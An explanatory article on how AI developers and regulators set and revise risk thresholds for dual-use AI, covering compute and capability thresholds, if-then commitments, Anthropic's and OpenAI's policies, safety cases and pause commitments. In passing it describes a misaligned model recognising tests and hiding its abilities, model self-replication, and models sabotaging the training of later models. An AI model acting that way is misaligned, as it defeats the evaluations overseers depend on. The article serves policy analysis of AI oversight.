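# Revising risk thresholds for dual-use AI systems

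## What a risk threshold is and what it means to revise one

Companies that build advanced AI models, and governments that regulate them, classify the models by how much harm they could do. A risk threshold is a boundary between two classes, set in advance. When a model crosses it, the developer must adopt stronger safeguards or the law imposes further duties. Thresholds matter most for dual-use AI systems, whose capabilities serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Because models improve within months, companies and governments have had to revise their thresholds repeatedly, and they disagree about how to do it.

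Computer security is an example of dual use. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a program can help maintainers repair it or help an intruder break in, and both do much the same work until the repair or attack itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, reports that the company's Astra model can both discover such flaws and work out how to attack through them, even in many systems with strong defences. It needs suitable tools and access to do this, but no step-by-step human direction.

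Biology has the same overlap. A model that can guide a student through a difficult laboratory procedure speeds up vaccine work, but it could also help an amateur produce a pathogen as a weapon. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered AI in 2014 hoping for faster progress against disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether anyone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. A developer that refused to build the capability would also give up its medical benefits. The practical question is how strong the capability may become before developers must increase protection.

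### The four parts of a threshold

A risk threshold for a dual-use AI system has four parts: a harm that people fear, a capability that would make the harm feasible, a test or other measurable stand-in for the capability, and the safeguards that take effect when the threshold is crossed.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology shows how these parts fit together. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link thresholds to safeguards. The harm is a biological or chemical attack by someone who could not have managed it alone. The capability is giving a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. To test for the capability, developers combine several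 kinds of evidence. For one of its 2025 models, Anthropic used uplift trials, which measure how much novices benefit from access to a model, along with a public set of biology questions and exercises in acquiring pathogens. Once a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, the company must have suitable security controls during development and robust safeguards against misuse before release.

Other companies describe the same danger differently. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, writes of a person with only introductory biology. Microsoft has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is rated "low" if it offers nothing beyond public information and "medium" if it gives some help to an expert with a known threat. It is rated "high" if it meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one, and "critical" if it helps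 an expert towards a highly dangerous novel threat or makes a known one much easier for someone with little skill. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies agree on what it can do.

### What the line measures

The lines also differ in how directly they relate to harm. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls into a regulated class. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or legal duties apply to a system. A risk threshold, in the strict sense, is the maximum tolerated likelihood of a harm of a given severity, though people often use the phrase for all these lines.

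The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a trade-off between how easy a threshold is to apply and how closely it tracks harm. Compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less of it. A compute threshold may therefore miss small harmful models while giving evaluators too many large harmless ones to test, and the Forum recommends it at best as an initial filter. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm, but they can miss how people will use the system after release. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm and are the hardest to apply.

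Some older industries have working risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The Forum points out that aviation regulators can draw on long records and well-understood failure modes. AI developers have neither, which explains why capability thresholds became the usual choice. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks.

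Meta has tried a fourth design, an outcome threshold. The company starts with a catastrophe it wants to prevent and writes down scenarios that would lead to it. Evaluators then judge whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios.

Compute and test scores are both proxies, measurable things that people use in place of the risk itself, and developers are still proposing new ones. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step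 reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous through better reasoning without any change in its perplexity.

### Risk tiers and the biosafety model

A series of thresholds divides systems into risk tiers, ordered classes that each have their own required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) introduced "AI Safety Levels" in the first company framework and said it had based them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Just as laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous organisms, developers would need stricter security and stricter limits on use for more capable models. In remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit later that year, Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule that requires the company to take certain precautions if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities.

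The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is about to handle, whereas an AI developer finds out what it has made by testing it. In the same remarks, Anthropic illustrated this uncertainty by asking its audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost. An AI developer therefore has to place a model in a tier and check the tiers themselves at about the same time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly allows for this by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the top tier, its developer must add a higher one.

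The main dates up to December 2026 are these:

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first company framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- December 2025: METR counts twelve company frameworks.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic's third version takes effect.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI is rewriting its framework, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
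- 1 September 2026: OpenAI designates Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level.
- 10 November 2026: Anthropic states that it has met its threshold for automated AI research, reports Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes frontier AI legislation; OpenAI proposes industry-wide thresholds.

### How a threshold goes out of date

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. The part of a threshold that needs updating varies, because each part can become outdated while the others remain sound.

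The danger that a threshold addresses can grow or shrink as the world around the model changes. Suppose a threshold addresses the danger of amateurs ordering hazardous genetic material by post. If suppliers begin to screen every order, the danger shrinks. If a well-funded group takes up the same project, the danger grows, and a threshold set with amateurs in mind may be in the wrong place. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting the threat landscape, which affects the level of risk even when no model has changed.

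Developers choose a capability for a threshold based on a theory of how a catastrophe would unfold. If that theory is wrong, the capability may not be linked to the harm. Anthropic had treated models' early ability to copy themselves and survive unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but in 2024 it concluded that this ability did not warrant them at the level it had first considered.

Tests usually become outdated fastest. The answers may leak into a model's training data, so that a high score overstates its ability, or a new technique may draw out abilities that the old procedure would have missed, so that the score understates it. A developer that looks only at the score cannot tell which error has occurred. Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. The same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so models below an unchanged threshold can be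 more dangerous than before.

Safeguards can become outdated even when the other parts remain sound. Attackers learn to get around a filter, or engineers invent a better protection than the one the framework requires. Detailed lists of controls are the most likely to become outdated this way, which is one reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future capability levels.

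### Four kinds of revision

A hypothetical company can show how the possible revisions differ. The company is concerned about an attack that shuts down a hospital network. Its threshold is the ability to break into a protected network without human help. It tests for this ability with forty practice intrusions, and a model that completes at least twenty counts as crossing the threshold. The company then withholds the model from public release until it can verify users' identities.

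Recalibration changes the number or the test but keeps the threshold's purpose. For example, solutions to the practice intrusions appear on the internet, so the company writes forty new intrusions. These turn out to be harder, so the company lowers the mark from twenty to fifteen to pick out models of the same ability as before.

Redefinition changes which danger the threshold covers or how it describes that danger. In this example, the company replaces "break into a protected network" with "break into a protected network and remain there undetected for a month". A model that had crossed the old threshold may immediately fall short of the new one.

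The company can also add or remove a risk category. It might add a threshold for mass persuasion after a run of manipulated elections, or delete a threshold for a risk that it now thinks another body should handle. Real companies' frameworks differ widely in which risks they cover. In the versions that METR compared, Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, while OpenAI's tracks neither.

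A company can also change what happens when a threshold is crossed while keeping the same harm, capability and test. For example, twenty successful intrusions might once have blocked release but now only require the company to publish a report within thirty days. The threshold's wording is the same, but the consequences of crossing it are much weaker. Anthropic's changelog includes revisions to each of these four elements.

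The size of an edit does not reliably show what kind of revision it is. OpenAI's biological threshold measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Replacing "2021" with "today" would be a one-word change but a major redefinition, because the threshold would then measure what a model adds to other current models instead of what AI adds to a world with hardly any.

### What a revision should hold constant

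People revising a threshold have to keep something fixed to tell whether the new threshold is stricter than the old one. This could be the capability the threshold covers, the absolute risk, the marginal risk (the risk a system adds to that already present from other systems and sources), or the number of developers under the rules.

A hypothetical law shows how far a threshold can diverge from the risk it is meant to address. The law imposes duties on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. When it passes, that amount of training produces a model barely able to break into protected networks unaided, and three developers exceed the threshold. Three years later, better algorithms produce the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty developers train above 10²⁶, and anyone can download a free model that has the ability.

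| Held constant | Where the line goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Down to 10²⁵ FLOP | That much training now yields the same ability |
| Absolute risk | Down or up, depending on an estimate | More capable models exist, but defenders may have improved as well |
| Marginal risk | Up, past the best free model | A model that only matches it adds little |
| Number of developers | Up, until three remain above it | Seventeen newcomers must fall outside |

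Two legislators who accept every fact in the example could vote to move the line in opposite directions.

Capability is the easiest of these to explain to the public, and it ties the rule to what alarmed people. But an ability that only one company has today may later be available on every laptop, and restricting new models would then achieve little.

Limiting absolute risk comes closest to the practice in aviation and nuclear power, but someone must decide which developers' risk to count. If each developer's models carry a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the chances are independent, three developers together produce a risk of about three in 10,000, and twenty produce about twenty in 10,000. A rule that holds each developer to the same figure therefore lets the total rise almost sevenfold as the number of developers grows from three to twenty. No single company controls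 the total risk from all developers, which Anthropic's policy now identifies as the risk that matters to society.

Measuring marginal risk avoids the objection that one developer is being punished for dangers that exist anyway. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But the result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline can produce what they call, following Alaga and Chen, a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose an attack has a yearly likelihood of one in 1,000 and each new model raises it by a tenth. Every release looks tolerable on its own, but after ten of them the likelihood is about 2.6 in 1,000, an increase of about 160 per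 cent over a baseline fixed at the start.

Keeping the number of covered developers constant has the most practical appeal, because regulators and outside evaluators can examine only a limited number of models, and small firms avoid the paperwork. In the example, though, it would leave out seventeen developers whose models have the ability that led the legislature to set the threshold.

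## The case for lines fixed in advance

Legislators who already know which developers a threshold will catch have reasons to set it high or low that have little to do with danger. Some people therefore want companies and governments to choose the threshold, the test and the consequences before any model comes close to the threshold, and to change them only by a procedure announced in advance.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the case for fixing lines in advance a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on that policy. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the fuller account. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

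### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release, or development itself, until they are. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the capability if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. Evaluators can try to test for a capability defined in this much detail.

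The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

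Testing is the hard step because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Evaluators can come closer by having volunteers work with a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future AI and advise novices over chat, to learn where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, often just questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on questions easier than the real task is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a high score calls for closer study because the model may still be a poor adviser.

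METR and Karnofsky both expect thresholds fixed in advance to appeal to people who disagree about how soon danger will come. People who think it will come soon should expect safeguards soon, and people who doubt it will ever come should expect little burden beyond the cost of testing. METR adds that this holds only if the tests are accurate enough.

A framework can name dangerous capabilities without committing the company to specific safeguards. Karnofsky notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the framework how the company would respond if a model reached one of those levels.

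### The buffer between the alarm and the danger

Developers train models in large steps, and serious tests take time, so a model can pass a dangerous level before anyone notices. Anthropic's first policy therefore designed the tests to give a warning early. It measured how early in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic aimed for a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level and promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

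The buffer between the alarm threshold and the dangerous level must be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the alarm threshold is 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase, at 396. The second test sets off the alarm while the model is still a third below the dangerous level, so training compute could grow by another factor of about 1.5 while the evaluators finish their work. If the developer had waited for an eightfold increase, the second test would have come at 792, after the model had passed the dangerous level.

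The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows where the 600 lies. Amodei (2023) told governments in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that general improvement was predictable but the arrival of a specific skill was not. A model can also gain ability from better tools or fine-tuning without a new large training run, so Anthropic added a round of tests every three months. Its sixfold buffer was a design target that no experiment had confirmed.

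The policy also specified what Anthropic would do after an alarm. If the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put the level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them.

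Some critics think that any such plan tempts developers to approach the threshold. *Science* published a recommendation by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for if-then commitments, and *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend the idea to an agreement between states. One reader objected that the plan amounted to racing to the brink and hoping to stop. A buffer below the threshold addresses that objection for a single developer that trusts its tests. It helps less when several developers compete, because the one with the smallest buffer can train furthest before it has to stop.

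### Why the timing matters

A company might spend a year and a large sum on a model, and have customers waiting for it, only to see it fail a biology test. Its staff will then look harder for flaws in the test than they would have if the model had passed, and they will find some, because every such test has flaws. Even if everyone is honest, the company can end up with a looser threshold than it would have chosen a year earlier, when no particular release was at stake.

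METR and Karnofsky leave this argument from motivated reasoning mostly implicit. It fits METR's demand that policy changes not happen in a "rushed or opaque way", and Karnofsky's warning that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

A threshold set in advance can still leave a lot to later judgement. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic reported that it had struggled to set strict thresholds for dangerous biology when it tested Claude 3, and had set a fairly low one instead. If a model crossed it, experts would discuss whether the model was dangerous or the threshold too cautious. Claude 3 stayed below the threshold. If it had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to decide what the threshold meant after the model was finished, which is the situation that commitment in advance should prevent.

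Standards may also slip without any single decision to lower them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers behave as if they had written their commitments some years ago. Its example is a hypothetical promise from 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and it claims that models have since met or nearly met every condition on its list. The exercise is a useful check on how far expectations have moved, but it is weak evidence about what anyone would have promised, because its author picked the conditions after seeing the results.

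Publication adds a second protection, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it wrote. Anthropic's first policy defined early self-replication as a 50 per cent success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. The company later replaced these provisional tasks with tests it considered a stronger measure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, records a dispute over whether that substitution required a formal policy update. Anthropic conceded that the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring one. The written threshold did not settle the dispute, but it gave readers something to compare the new tests with.

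More precise wording helps only if someone can measure what the words describe. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggests numerical risk levels that would set the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level a hundred times lower than the threshold for its fourth. If the fourth level began at a yearly risk of one in 10,000 before safeguards, the third would begin at one in a million. Outsiders could easily read these figures but would struggle to verify them.

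Facts about the testing are easier to check. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details that developers could disclose, including which internal teams and outside bodies will test a model and what resources and how much time they will have. A reader who learns that the evaluators had four days has some idea of how much to trust the result, even if the result stays secret.

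### Planning around a known line

When a threshold is set in advance, people also know what to prepare. Amodei reported that Anthropic's security, misuse and research teams had greatly increased hiring so that safeguards for the third level would be ready when the models were. He advised other companies to treat a missed safety deadline as something that could stop training and delay products. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

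If a line fixed in advance requires every leading developer to have strong protection against theft before training its next model, developers will compete to build that protection. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top" of this kind. He and METR still accept an escape clause for a developer that has strong reason to think others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models. METR would require the developer first to exhaust other remedies, then to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own development is no longer safe. The clause makes it easier for companies to sign a commitment, but it also makes the commitment less reliable, because if each company's restraint depends on the others', one defection can release them all.

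Governments have an interest in knowing in advance where companies will draw the line. The UK government announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories included the large American companies, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". Companies were to take input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also promised to explain what they would do if a model met or exceeded the "pre-defined thresholds". If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or release the model.

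In these commitments, competing companies from several countries agreed to set their lines in advance, but each company still chose its own, so two signatories could stop at very different points and both keep their commitments. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and IBM and Samsung had published documents similar to the frameworks that METR compared.

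Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which companies and institutes would try out commitments for a year or two, standards bodies and auditors would follow, and legislators would then write rules based on the practices that had worked. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers six capabilities that could deserve such preparation. The newsletter Transformer describes a related proposal for governments to match candidate policies to possible future conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, before those conditions arise.

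### Defining the next level before reaching the current one

Anyone who sets thresholds in advance must decide how far ahead to set them. In its first policy, Anthropic defined its second and third safety levels. It promised to define the tests for the fourth before training any model that passed the warning threshold for the third, to define the fifth before training a fourth-level model, and so on. Anthropic has since removed this rule.

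Anthropic argued that a full set of levels written in 2023 would almost certainly have aged badly, since the higher ones concerned systems that nobody had built. But if the next level were left undefined, a model could exceed the highest defined level before there were rules to cover it. Defining one level at a time meant that some safeguard would always govern the next model, and the people writing each level could learn from the models just below it. Amodei said in his summit remarks that the fourth level must be "rigorously defined" by the time the third was reached.

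Supporters of precommitment care whether a company defines its next threshold before or after a model reaches the existing one. G42, in its framework as quoted by METR, also promises to define a more advanced threshold, but only once a model has reached the existing one. By then the company has a model whose release depends on where it sets the new threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, the company would have had to stop training if it failed to write the next definition, so delay would have hurt the company itself.

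That pressure could also have produced a bad definition. A team that cannot resume training until it has defined the next danger has a reason to do so quickly or loosely. Anthropic expected the fourth level to be difficult to test for in any case, because a misaligned model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and evaluators might fail to predict what many copies of a model could do together. Only outside criticism could show whether a definition written under that deadline was good.

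### Changing a line by an announced procedure

Supporters of fixed lines expect to revise them, but they care about who makes the change, when, and who can see it. In its 2023 text, METR asks for opportunities for third-party critique and for changes to be made openly and without haste. Most other parts of the revision process appear in the company policies and legal texts that METR later compared, and the rest follow from the argument about motivated reasoning.

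| Element | Written or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version number and date | Written | EU Code of Practice |
| Public changelog | Written | Anthropic's 2025 policy; the EU Code requires a changelog but does not always require its publication |
| Reasons for each change | Written | EU Code; California's Senate Bill 53, for material changes |
| Publication before the change takes effect | Written | Anthropic, from its first policy onwards |
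| A minimum notice period | Inferred | Critics need time to respond |
| Board approval | Written | Anthropic; Magic, a developer of coding models |
| Outside approval | Inferred | Magic and G42 provide for outside advice or review, which falls short of a veto |
| No loosening while a model is under assessment | Inferred | The pressure to loosen is greatest then |

Publishing a change before it takes effect can mean very little without a notice period, because a company could post a new policy in the morning and apply it in the afternoon. The California law gives developers up to 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Microsoft promises in its framework to publish updates when it adopts them, "where appropriate". In each case, readers learn of the change, but they may learn too late for their objections to alter it.

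A company can also say in advance which reasons it will accept for loosening a threshold. Anthropic's first policy allowed a model to move down a level if defences against the danger improved or if the dangerous information became more widely available. Information available from other companies' language models did not count, because otherwise each developer could cite the others' models and all of them could loosen their thresholds together. The policy also allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, after consulting governments.

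The ban on loosening during an assessment is the strictest item in the table, and Anthropic's first policy did not include it. If the company judged that an alarm had been too cautious, and confirmed that the model was not near the next level, it could write new tests, amend the published policy and resume training. This exception is sensible because some alarms will be false, and METR itself worried about tests that "constantly sound false alarms". But under the policy, the company that wanted to resume training made the judgement. An outside reviewer could instead decide whether the alarm was false while the old threshold stayed in force. This would keep the exception and remove most of the temptation to dismiss a valid alarm.

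### When the line is in the wrong place

All of this assumes that people can choose a sensible threshold for a system that does not exist yet, and they may not be able to. A wrong guess about how a catastrophe would happen can halt useful work, or lead a company to pay for protection against a minor danger while it fails to monitor a serious one. Anthropic's reversal on self-replication shows that the worry is realistic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the AI Action Summit, reports that uncertainty about how to model risk had led developers to set their thresholds in different ways.

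Karnofsky grants much of this. He expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that risks nobody had yet considered might prove more important. He also excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, which he thinks people may handle better by watching and responding. He argues that different dangers often call for the same protection. Strong security for model weights is useful whether the thief wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a company that built it for the wrong reason would not have wasted its money. But this argument works badly for a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, because the filter does nothing about cyberattacks.

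A threshold fixed in advance is better treated as provisional, with a set date for review. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends releasing risk-management measures early and improving them through use, much as companies do with products. OpenAI already reviews its framework at least once a year, and Microsoft discusses possible improvements to its own every six months. The argument for precommitment also suggests that the old threshold should stay in force unless the review changes it. Otherwise a company could escape a threshold by letting its review lapse.

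A fixed review date limits how long a mistaken threshold can stand before it is reconsidered. Suppose a company sets a threshold in January with a review due in July, and a model crosses it in May. If the threshold concerns the wrong capability, the company keeps needless safeguards in place for about two months. But in July the reviewers will be deciding on a threshold that is holding back a particular model, under the same commercial pressure that setting the threshold early was meant to avoid. Someone with no stake in the release would have to make that decision. In 2024, Karnofsky thought that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation, and he described both as still to be built.

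## The case for safety arguments in place of fixed lines

Within two years, Karnofsky came to think that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, the policy dropped its implied promise to pause whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends keeping thresholds broad and having developers argue, case by case, that they have contained the risk.

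A safety argument, usually called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Karnofsky models the approach on American drug regulation, in which an applicant must address certain topics but has some freedom in how it shows that the risk is low. Under a fixed line, a developer whose model reaches a certain test score must install a listed set of safeguards, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose the safeguards but requires it to show that they are enough.

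### Thresholds, plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out its thresholds in a table that separates what the company plans to do, whatever its competitors do, from what it thinks every leading developer should have to do. In shortened form:

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
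| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind | Keep or improve its existing third-level protections | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument for well-resourced attackers, to a higher standard |
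| Sabotage sensitive work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on its monitoring | Argue that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of AI development and study its models' behaviour | Argue that outside users, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

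The third-level protections include filters for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It does not say that it expects to do so for novel weapons, where the recommendation would probably require level 4 security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment from the research centre GovAI, describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. For automated research, Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee safety on its own. For the most capable models, therefore, the company's promises fall furthest short of its recommendations.

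Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong. It thinks third parties should decide which developers must submit arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, preferably under harmonised national rules. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review them voluntarily. This is the most defensible form of the proposal because the developer would choose its evidence but someone else would judge it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the structure and reworded several thresholds.

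### Why Anthropic gave up detailed lists

Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be much less clear than the company had expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

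Anthropic switched on its third-level protections in May 2025 as a precaution. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single line would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

Karnofsky also argues that fixed lines distort testing. People understood the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers at its higher thresholds. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models almost as severely as a pause would. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although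 he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Supporters of precommitment worry that a company with a finished model will loosen the threshold. Karnofsky's account suggests that a company that cannot easily do so may skew the measurement instead. He saw this as an insider, but he also has an interest in the outcome. An outside evaluator could also reduce the pressure to skew results without changing the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), repeats a sharper reply from the LessWrong commenter aysja, who argues that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed.

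The old requirements produced results when staff knew what they were trying to build. Karnofsky credits them with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, on certain dangerous subjects. That work needed many teams to cooperate, and a public goal helped get their attention. The security requirement worked less well because staff disagreed about whether it covered skilled insiders. The company concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected many ordinary security improvements. He would still use detailed lists for dangers that developers understand fairly well, and ask for safety arguments about the others.

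### When one developer pauses alone

Anthropic's other reason for the change is that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on leading models.

Whether this is right depends on how competitors respond. Suppose a careful developer adds a yearly catastrophe risk of one in 1,000 and each of two competitors adds three in 1,000, for a total of about seven in 1,000. If the careful developer pauses and its customers and researchers move to the competitors, each competitor's risk might rise to four in 1,000, raising the total to eight. If each competitor's risk rises only to 3.2 in 1,000, the pause lowers the total to 6.4. Anthropic's policy does not estimate this response. The company writes that the harmful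 situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments while the evidence remained ambiguous, and expects that Anthropic would simply look alarmist. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but has little confidence that anyone can specify that situation in advance. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have spurred collective action. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending release would not have the same effect.

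In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost". The pause makes it harder to claim that a leading developer will never stop by itself, but it does not show whether total risk fell. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that developers need shared standards so that caution does not put them at a disadvantage.

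### A commitment that can lapse

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors. One applies when Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under this commitment, Anthropic must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed until it can.

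Suppose Anthropic reaches this position in March. Its staff find that a senior employee could remove the model's restrictions without anyone noticing, so the safety argument fails and the company delays the model while it repairs its controls. In June a competitor releases a model of similar ability. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its commitment to delay ends even though the repairs are unfinished.

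Anthropic would still have to delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or will soon have them, could make a strong safety argument of its own. It would then have to match their overall level of protection. If even one of them, such as the new competitor, cannot make such an argument or reveals too little for anyone to tell, this commitment does not apply either, and Anthropic may release the model with the flaw.

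Karnofsky prefers this to a rule that would require a pause unless competitors could show they were careful. He argues that companies know little about each other's safeguards, and that such a rule could force Anthropic into a very costly delay that nobody thought useful. He describes the competitor commitments mainly as a signal of intentions and expects them to have little effect in either direction. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs about the same or less, though it does not commit to delaying a model in the meantime.

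### Risk Reports and public goals

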